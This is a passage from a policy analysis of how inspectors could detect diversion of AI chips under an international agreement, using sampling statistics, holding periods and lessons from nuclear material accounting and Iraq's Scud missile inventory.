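The required sample size is roughly three times the number of claims divided by the number of false claims, as long as the sample is a small share of all claims.

Checking individual claims of chip failure detects diversion far more easily than the statistical test does. A government that hid 33,000 diverted chips among 40,000 real failures would claim 73,000 failures, 45% of them false. Checking five of those claims at random would expose at least one false claim 95% of the time.

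In the manual's example, a uranium plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each, and inspectors want to notice if 1,500 kg is missing. A diverter would empty as few containers as possible, since each falsified container is another chance of getting caught, so the inspectors plan for 75 empty ones. The formula gives 470 checks. The diverter could also remove a little uranium from every container, which is harder to detect, so the manual prescribes separate samples and better instruments for that case. A diverter can't remove 2% of a working chip. The closest equivalent is to take one GPU from each eight-GPU board, which inspectors can detect by counting the GPUs on every board they check.

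Spreading false claims over many sites does not help the operator either. If inspectors check the same fraction of claims at every site, the chance of escaping detection at each one is $\beta^{M_k/M}$, where $M_k$ is the number of false claims there, and the product of these chances is $\beta$. For 20 sites with 2,000 claims each, 6 checks per site would find at least one of 1,000 false claims about 95% of the time. In the manual's three examples of spreading a 1,500 kg diversion over a plant's different kinds of material, the diverter's chance of escaping detection is between 4.3% and 4.9%.

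The formula assumes that checking a false claim always exposes it. If the operator has put a diverted chip's label on a dead chip and inspectors notice this only half the time, they need about twice as many checks. Dead chips cannot sign with their device keys, so inspectors would have to rely on marks on the package, the manufacturer's records or an examination of the silicon.

The opposite error is an honest claim that fails the check, for example because a technician tied the wrong tag to a board. Under the manual's rule, a single defect in the sample counts as detection, which keeps the sample small. If one honest claim in 1,000 had the wrong tag, 120 checks would find at least one such mistake 11% of the time, and 1,180 checks would do so 69% of the time. The manual lists several responses to a defect, such as inspecting every item or letting the plant correct its records before another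 inspection. According to the manual, though, inspectors will usually work out how much the defect could have changed MUF.

### Watching the destruction, or delaying it

Inspectors learn nothing from a random check if the operator shreds the boards before filing its claims, because they can sample only the paperwork. The operator should therefore list the serial numbers first and keep the boards until inspectors have chosen which ones to examine. The choice has to be unpredictable, because an operator who knew it in advance would keep those boards and divert others.

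Baker describes "elimination inspections" for this stage. Inspectors would attend some of the destructions, and unattended surveillance equipment would record the others. This gives evidence for every chip, but it depends on cameras the operator cannot tamper with and on someone matching each serial number to the board going into the furnace.

Baker's alternative is to store each chip until it is obsolete. The chip stays on the book list, and inspectors can count it like any other. They do not need to check whether it still works, because a chip in a sealed store does no computing. Baker includes this waiting period in a combination of measures that he thinks could detect attempted diversions at least 90% of the time.

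The storage period would have to last years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the life cycle of AI chips at "typically only a few years". With a three-year wait, the imaginary country would have 120,000 scrapped chips in storage, equal to 12% of its working fleet. Old chips can also remain useful, since the second-hand V100 cluster could still run a large language model. A country that badly needed secret computing might accept them, so storage should probably still end with witnessed destruction.

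Holding periods are useful at ordinary sites too. Without one, an operator could answer any request for a particular chip by saying that it left last week. Baker suggests requiring data centres and storage facilities to keep each chip for a minimum time after receiving it, so that operators cannot use this excuse for many chips at once.

### Sampling installed chips by serial number

The national example assumed that inspectors read a million serial numbers. They could instead check a random sample, a procedure that Baker borrows from Shavit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling chips to find traces of a forbidden training run. The number of chips to check is roughly proportional to the stock and falls as the forbidden run gets larger. Shavit estimates that an agency about the size of the IAEA could monitor for the largest runs in the paper.

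By the sampling formula, inspectors need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 diverted chips in a fleet of a million, and about 3,000 checks if only 1,000 chips were diverted. If one chip in 10,000 is missing because of an honest mistake, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such chip 26% of the time, so inspectors could not treat a single missing chip as proof of diversion. Unless they can explain each absence, they could raise the alarm only at 3 or more missing chips, but they would then need about 5,700 checks, nearly twice as many, to keep a 95% chance of detecting the 1,000 diverted chips.

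The imaginary country would need about 5,700 checks of installed chips and 1,180 of scrapped ones. That total is still modest compared with the IAEA's work. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine roughly 140,000 items a year and verify about 25,000 seals, so the chip checks would equal around 5% of the number of items.

Inspectors might not have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the export authority picks serial numbers and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip smuggled abroad would probably not arrive in time. Staff could examine the returned chips in person, which would make a replica or a swapped serial number much easier to spot than in a video or on a quick tour, but they would need training and secure storage.

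Avellar and Grunewald expect that the requests would add little to the work of data centres, which already replace failed chips. They cite the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.45% a year. Whether they are right depends on how many diverted chips inspectors want to be able to detect. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would need 4,500 replacements a year. A programme designed to detect 10,000 diverted chips would add 300 returns, or 7%, but one designed to detect 1,000 would add 3,000, or 67%.

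A timing test could also show roughly where a running chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signed challenge and measures how long it takes to answer. Because signals have a maximum speed, a fast answer means that the chip is close. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and report that NVIDIA is developing the technology for its Blackwell chips. The test would cover all installed chips instead of a sample, but it couldn't locate chips in boxes or in transit, and operators could try to fool it with faster or slower network routes.

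### When the operator gains from bad records

The operator could benefit from raising the error rates that inspectors try to measure. A high declared failure rate makes false scrap claims harder to detect, and sloppy records can hide missing chips.

Suppose one chip in 10,000 goes missing by mistake, but the operator has persuaded inspectors that the rate is one in 1,000. In the country with a million chips, inspectors would then expect 1,000 missing chips and raise the alarm if more than 1,052 were missing. Only about 100 would be missing by mistake, so the operator could divert about 950 before the total passed that threshold. If inspectors used the correct rate, the operator could divert only about 16.

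The detection limit also assumes that the operator decides how many chips to take without knowing how many have failed or gone missing, but the operator can count first. A government that knows it had 40,000 real failures can add 16,000 false claims and stay just under the alarm at 56,450. In a year with 30,000 failures, it can add 26,000. It can take about 16,000 chips a year on average this way, and the test never raises an alarm. At the site with 10,000 chips, an operator who knows about every honest loss can bring total losses up to 3, which lets it take two chips a year on average.

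Inspectors could respond by adding up several years of results, but this helps only if they know the rates well. If the record error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the limit for a five-year total is 74 chips, or about 15 a year instead of 33. If that rate is uncertain by 30%, the limit stays at about 100 a year.

A treaty should therefore cap these allowances before anyone looks at an operator's records. Nuclear accounting does something similar. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) applied the international standard of 0.3% of throughput for sigma-MUF. A plant cannot justify a larger sigma by pointing to its own inaccurate scales. In their model plants, scrap and waste contributed significantly to the measurement uncertainty, and they concluded that handling them better would improve detection.

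Their figures also reveal a weakness in caps that are percentages. Reardon and colleagues wanted to detect 75 kg of uranium-235, which corresponds to 2,500 kg of uranium at the enrichment they assumed. The standard deviations they give for three plants that meet the 0.3% standard lead to these detection limits for a test of MUF alone:

| Plant throughput a year | Sigma-MUF | Detection limit | Below 2,500 kg? |
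|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 596 kg | 1,960 kg | Yes |
| 400 tonnes | 1,189 kg | 3,910 kg | No |
| 600 tonnes | 1,781 kg | 5,860 kg | No |

If a country's fleet grew from one million to ten million chips while its error rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, give or take 30%, the detection limit would rise from 100 diverted chips to about 990. A cap should therefore limit both the rate and the number of missing chips a country may leave unexplained.

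A cap on all scrapped chips could put an honest operator in breach. Oak Ridge's Titan lost several GPUs a day at its worst, and even three a day would be 6% a year, which would exceed a 5% cap. A cap on removals without proof would let an operator scrap any number of chips as long as it kept them all for inspection, so Oak Ridge would have complied if it had kept the dead boards.

An honest operator with poor records would still sometimes exceed the cap. The treaty could treat this as an accounting failure rather than evidence of diversion, and require more frequent inspections. Operators would then bear the consequences of bad bookkeeping, whereas a generous allowance would let them benefit from it. A cap that is too strict could drive operators to hide honest mistakes, so the first cap should probably be set after a closely watched trial.

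### How many chips are worth worrying about

Whether a detection limit is good enough depends on what a diverter could do with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale computing, meaning "thousands of AI chips for multiple months". In earlier calculations, Baker treated the use of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year as a serious violation. One of his reference points was PaLM, a 2022 Google language model trained on about 6,000 chips for two months.

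By these standards, a test that only compares claimed scrap with a predicted rate is useless at national scale. Its detection limit of 33,000 chips is about the size of the 32,000-GPU cluster Meta uses for a recurring training job. Knowing the rate to within 0.27 percentage points would lower the limit only to 8,900. If every removal is proved, the limit is 33 to 100 chips, well below any of these quantities.

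Diverted chips also accumulate, because they can be used for several years. A government that always stayed just below the alarm threshold could collect about 49,000 chips in three years under the scrap test with the uncertain rate. If every removal were proved and record errors were uncertain by 30%, it could collect about 160 in the same period, even if it knew exactly how many chips had gone missing by accident.

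The quantity of concern may shrink as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips. If it fell to a few hundred, the limit of about 340 for a country with proof for 99% of its removals would no longer be low enough, but the limit of 33 still would be.

Estimates of smuggling to China give some idea of how many chips people try to move. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that hundreds of controlled chips would reach the country in 2023, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. It also forecast 5,500 chips for 2025 if smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. The interval for that forecast ran from 150 to 200,000, with a 20% chance of more than 25,000. The paper expected about 1,500 chips if shell companies placed many small orders with distributors, and about 14,000 if front companies posing as cloud providers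 bought in bulk.

These are forecasts from 2023 with very wide error bars, and later reports suggest larger flows. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to authorise chips over mobile networks, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA GPUs reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips. Even at $100,000 per chip, it is 10,000, nearly twice what Grunewald and Aird forecast for the whole year. The paper also describes a 2026 indictment over more than $300 million of servers, allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. At $30,000 per chip, that would be up to 10,000 chips, but the servers contain other parts and some held cheaper gaming GPUs, so the actual number could differ a lot.

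If these estimates are roughly right, smugglers have moved as many chips in a quarter as the imaginary country could hide in a year of scrap claims. A test with a limit of 33 or 100 would easily detect diversions of that size, but only if the chips were on a book list. According to *5G CATS*, investigators pieced these cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later. Many of the chips never reached a data centre that anyone inspected. An inventory test could catch such diversions only if the register started at the factory and inspectors compared what each seller shipped with what each buyer reported receiving.

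## What to do about each missing chip: investigate all or set a threshold

The detection limits in the previous section apply to totals. Inspectors who compare serial lists also learn which particular chips nobody can find. They could insist on tracing every one, or they could accept a certain number of losses and act only when there are more.

### The case for tracing every chip

In nuclear areas that hold only countable items, inspectors expect the records and the count to match exactly, and they investigate any difference. Under the same rule for chips, they would investigate every missing serial number, however large the fleet.

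Investigators always have somewhere to start looking for a missing chip, because it has a manufacturer, a delivery date, a slot and a date when somebody last read its serial number. If 40 kg of uranium is missing from a plant's balance, nobody can say which drum it came from, because the gap may be the sum of thousands of small weighing errors.

A threshold also lets a diverter take some chips without triggering an investigation. The government in the previous section that always stayed just below the alarm could collect about 160 chips in three years, even though inspectors had proof for every scrapped chip. If inspectors investigated each missing chip, that government would need a separate story for each one, and inspectors could check every story against shipping papers, camera footage and other people's records.

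### The case for a threshold

The imaginary country with a million chips would have about 100 innocent absences a year. If one missing chip were a breach, every large country would be in breach every year. A breach would then not show who was diverting chips, and rival governments could bring it up whenever it suited them.

Searches can also be expensive. Northeast Utilities, an American power company, spent $9 million looking for two missing fuel rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At $4.5 million each, tracing 100 chips would cost $450 million, and the chips would be worth only $3 million at the illustrative price of $30,000 per chip. Looking for a chip should be far cheaper than looking for radioactive rods under water. Some searches will still fail however long they go on, so inspectors need a rule for what to conclude when they stop.

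### Tracing first, then testing what is left

The two approaches are compatible because inspectors can be required to trace every missing chip, then apply a threshold for accusing somebody only to the chips they still can't explain. Nuclear regulators separate the two tasks in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Material Control and Accounting Plan*, a 2013 draft for plants with weapons-usable material, covers item discrepancies in their own section under alarm resolution and the standard error of the inventory difference in a separate chapter on statistics.

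Tracing makes the test more sensitive because it removes honest absences from the count but leaves diverted chips in it. The table continues the example of a million chips with 100 expected absences. It assumes that inspectors know that rate exactly and that no diverted chip gets a false explanation.

| Honest absences that tracing explains | Expected number left | Alarm at | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
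| None | 100 | 118 | 34 |
| 50% | 50 | 63 | 24 |
| 90% | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| 99% | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Investigating absences helps more when the error rate is uncertain. If the rate could be 30% higher or lower, explaining 90% of the absences lowers the limit from about 100 chips to about 14.

Those figures depend on the explanations being true. If an operator could use forged paperwork to explain half of its diverted chips, the limit of 11 would rise to about 25. Inspectors also have to search as hard in later inventories as in the trial audit that sets the expected number of leftovers. If they search harder in the trial, they will expect too few leftovers and accuse honest operators.

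### The fuel rods at Millstone

In 1972, staff at Millstone Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in Connecticut, took apart a fuel assembly, a bundle of rods filled with uranium. They reassembled it in 1974 but left out two damaged rods, which they stored in a container in the spent fuel pool. This account comes from *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

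The rods had serial numbers, BKO136 and BPO406. In May 1979 staff wrote inventory cards for them, but nobody updated the cards when the rods moved. In 1980 somebody revised the map of the pool and accidentally deleted the rods' location. The annual inventories then found nothing wrong for 20 years because people no longer looked for the rods, so a zero difference was no evidence that everything was there.

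Engineers noticed the problem in 2000, when they compared all the records with the contents of the pool. At first they took it for a paperwork error. By 12 September they had searched the recorded locations without success, which started a 30-day deadline for telling the regulator, the NRC. The NRC heard about it informally on 16 November, 65 days later. Its investigators found no sign that anyone had delayed the report on purpose.

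Northeast Utilities, which ran the plant at the time, concluded that workers had probably mistaken the rods for power monitors, which are detectors of similar size and shape, and cut them up in the autumn of 1979. Staff routinely cut such monitors into shorter lengths before packing them as waste. The pieces probably went to a burial site for low-level waste between 1985 and 1992. According to the NRC (2002), the last record that places the rods in the pool dates from 1980, so if this theory is right, the rods had already been cut up by then.

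The regulator agreed with the theory and found no evidence of theft. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2002) tripled the standard $96,000 fine to $288,000 because no power reactor had lost highly radioactive fuel before. The whole fine was for the accounting failures, although GAO describes it as covering the late report too. The plant's new owner, Dominion (2002), did not contest the fine, and Northeast Utilities reimbursed Dominion for it.

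The unaccounted-for rods at Millstone were lost and probably buried by mistake, and nobody has found them. By 2004 the NRC had completed safety analyses for two possible burial sites, in South Carolina and Washington state.

Part of the case against theft was that spent fuel can kill an unprotected person within minutes, and that detectors sound an alarm if somebody lifts it out of the pool. A chip has neither safeguard, so with the same gaps in the records, inspectors could not have ruled out that somebody had carried a missing chip out of the building and sold it.

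Millstone also supports the argument for investigating small losses, because the search there led the NRC to check other plants. At Vermont Yankee in 2004, NRC inspectors asked about two pieces of fuel rod, 9 and 17.75 inches long, that were not in their recorded location. Staff found them three months later in an aluminium cylinder in the same pool, after the owner had spent several million dollars on the search. At Humboldt Bay in California, three 18-inch segments were in the pool in 1968 according to one record, but another implied that they had left with their assembly in 1969. That case was still open when GAO published its report.

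GAO also found that plants disagreed about what counted as a physical inventory. Some checked the serial number of every assembly, while one site's annual inventory was a review of paperwork in an office. The NRC's regulations defined the term only broadly, its guidance for spent fuel did not define it at all, and an NRC official told GAO that nobody had thought it needed clarifying. The NRC had also stopped its routine inspections of this accounting in 1988. A chip treaty that required inspectors to trace every missing serial number would achieve little if operators could decide what counted as reading a serial number.

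### Iraq's Scud missiles

Iraq imported 819 Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up all missiles with a range above 150 km, and a UN commission, UNSCOM, had to verify that Iraq did.

Inspectors first estimated how many Iraqi missiles were missing by subtracting those fired or destroyed from the total. In November 1991 a spokesman said this left about 300, and that inspectors had different opinions about what the number meant (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The suspicion that Iraq was hiding missiles was partly justified, since it had declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008). In March 1992 Iraq claimed that it had secretly destroyed the hidden weapons the previous summer.

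UNSCOM then examined documents and dug up remains, some of which still had serial numbers. By November 1997 it was satisfied that it had accounted for 817 of the 819. Remains of other items were much less complete. Inspectors found no trace of about 50 warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, or of seven missiles or engines made in Iraq, according to UNSCOM's final report, published in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999).

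According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, UNSCOM called an item unaccounted for if the documents or remains were missing or inconsistent, whether or not Iraq still had it. An item could also be called accounted for when nobody had seen proof. The Arms Control Association says inspectors had verified the destruction or use of the 817 missiles, but UNMOVIC (2003), the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, could not independently verify Iraq's claim to have used 14 of them as targets for an interceptor. It reported that Iraq might have kept some missiles.

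Governments often treated the gap as an estimate of a hidden stock. According to the US Department of Defense, the head of the CIA said in 1992 that Iraq had kept "perhaps hundreds" of missiles, and his successor estimated 100 to 200. In February 1999 a British minister told Parliament that UNSCOM had accounted for all but two missiles but that Iraq might have concealed a small number (Hansard 1999). The compilation *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons* quotes a 2002 British dossier that put the hidden force at up to 20. It also quotes the CIA, which wrote that year that discrepancies in Iraq's declarations "suggest" a small remaining force.

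After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a team that the United States and its allies sent to look for banned weapons, recovered an Iraqi list with the serial number of every imported Scud. The list gives a fate for 816 of them, such as firing in the war with Iran or destruction in 1991. None of the fates is concealment, although Iraqis compiled the list and might have left that out. The other three had separate explanations:

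- Missile 853667 was missing because somebody had used its engine in a flight test in December 1990 in place of engine 878426, which the records listed as fired. Inspectors had found the remains of 878426, and tests showed that it had never been fired.
- A warhead linked to missile 853648 turned up in the debris in 1992 under a different number. Nobody could find it at a recheck in 1996.
- For missile 866417, the only possible trace was a nozzle on which inspectors in 1992 could read only some of the digits. The numbers they guessed belonged to no missile delivered to Iraq, and the nozzle had also disappeared by 1996.

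The Iraq Survey Group considered the last two cases still incomplete, so after 13 years, an invasion and the recovery of Iraq's own files, the fate of two of the 819 missiles was still unclear. The same share of a million chips would be about 2,400.

The list that explained the swapped engine could have helped much earlier, but Iraqi officials reportedly never gave it to the UN. They had based their declaration to the UN on interviews with more than 100 eyewitnesses rather than on matching serial numbers.

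In August 1998, Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had none. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the information needed to settle the question. A chip treaty should put the burden of explanation on the operator for the same reason. But an operator's failure to explain a missing chip is only weak evidence that the operator still has it, so inspectors should publish the number of open cases separately from any estimate of diversion.

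### Steps for tracing a chip

Both cases suggest an order for the search, with the cheap checks first:

1. Recheck the reading. Inspectors go back to the slot, look at the neighbouring shelves and open closed boxes, since the Vermont Yankee pieces were in the right pool but the wrong container. They can then seal the boxes they have checked so that nobody has to open them next time. They should check the book entry too. In an online copy of the Scud list, the number 831347 appears between 841342 and 841354, and is probably a mistyped 841347.
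2. Search the lists of other sites, including chips in transit and chips that the records list as destroyed. One American plant shipped one more fuel rod than planned in 1990 and noticed only in 1991. The Scud engine shows why destroyed items belong in the search. If a technician shreds the wrong board, one serial goes missing and another that should be gone is still on the shelf.
3. Ask the manufacturer whether the board came in for repair and whether a replacement went out under a new number. Most of these questions would go to one company, because NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, as the notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies point out.
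4. If the operator says that it scrapped the chip, ask for the remains, including the part with the serial number. Inspectors should photograph that part and keep it, so that they do not lose evidence between two visits as happened in Iraq. They should also compare the story with outside records. UNSCOM obtained documents showing that two turbo-pumps had reached Iraq six months after Iraq said it had used them.
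5. Watch for the serial to reappear, for example in a warranty claim, an advertisement for used hardware or a server that connects to the manufacturer's software services. A serial that turns up in another country is strong evidence, but silence is weak evidence, because a diverted chip can run offline or under a false number.
6. Report the chip as found, explained or open. The report should be due by a fixed date even if the search continues, as the NRC's 30-day rule requires for missing nuclear material. An open serial stays on a permanent list.

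A case should stay open even if someone claims that the missing chip was stolen. In 1997 Iraq said that somebody had stolen a trailer suitable for launching missiles, and six years later UNMOVIC was still asking for it.

### Patterns among the missing serials

Suppose 10 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are still unexplained. Inspectors expected 10 and the alarm level is 16, so the total is unremarkable. But suppose the fleet arrived in 50 shipments of 2,000 chips, and three of the missing chips came in the same shipment.

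To judge this, inspectors can use the earlier binomial formula for comparing a site with its peers, replacing the site's share of the fleet with the shipment's. With 10 missing chips and a share of 2%, the chance that at least 3 of them belong to this shipment is 0.09%. That figure applies if inspectors already suspected this shipment. If they noticed it only after looking at all 50 shipments, they should multiply by 50, which gives about 4%. Three chips from one shipment are therefore worth a closer look. Two would mean very little, because there is a 62% chance that at least two of the 10 share a shipment.

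A cluster is evidence of a shared cause, and the cause may be innocent.

| Missing chips have in common | Innocent cause to check | Possible diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | Lost delivery form, or a batch of bad labels | Somebody removed chips before they arrived |
| Newest model | More handling while staff install them | Buyers want these chips most |
| Date of last report | Planned removal that nobody recorded | One truckload left the site |

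If a single lost form explains a group of missing chips, inspectors should count it as one mistake. If the missing chips are all the newest model but came from different shipments and buildings, a single lost form can't explain them, and the case for diversion is stronger.

When inspectors can guess in advance which chips a diverter would want, they can test that group separately. Say the newest model makes up 10% of the 100,000 chips. The expected number of missing chips of that model is 1, so the alarm is raised at 4 missing chips and the detection limit is 4 chips, compared with 11 for the whole fleet. The extra test uses 1.9 percentage points of the 5% false alarm allowance, which raises the alarm level for the whole fleet from 16 to 17. A diverter could avoid taking a disproportionate share of the newest model by taking chips in proportion to the fleet, but then nine out of ten would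 be older models.

The share has to be calculated from the right comparison group. The three problem Scuds all arrived in 1985 or 1986. According to the Iraqi list, every missile delivered before 1985 had been fired, used in training or tests, or returned, and nearly all were fired in the war with Iran. The right group is therefore the 494 missiles delivered from 1985 onwards, of which 301 arrived in 1985 or 1986. If any three of the 494 were equally likely to go missing, the chance that all three would come from those two years is 23%. Using all 819 deliveries lowers the chance to 4.9%, which makes the pattern seem significant. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake by comparing missing spare boards with the whole fleet, when most of the fleet is bolted into racks.
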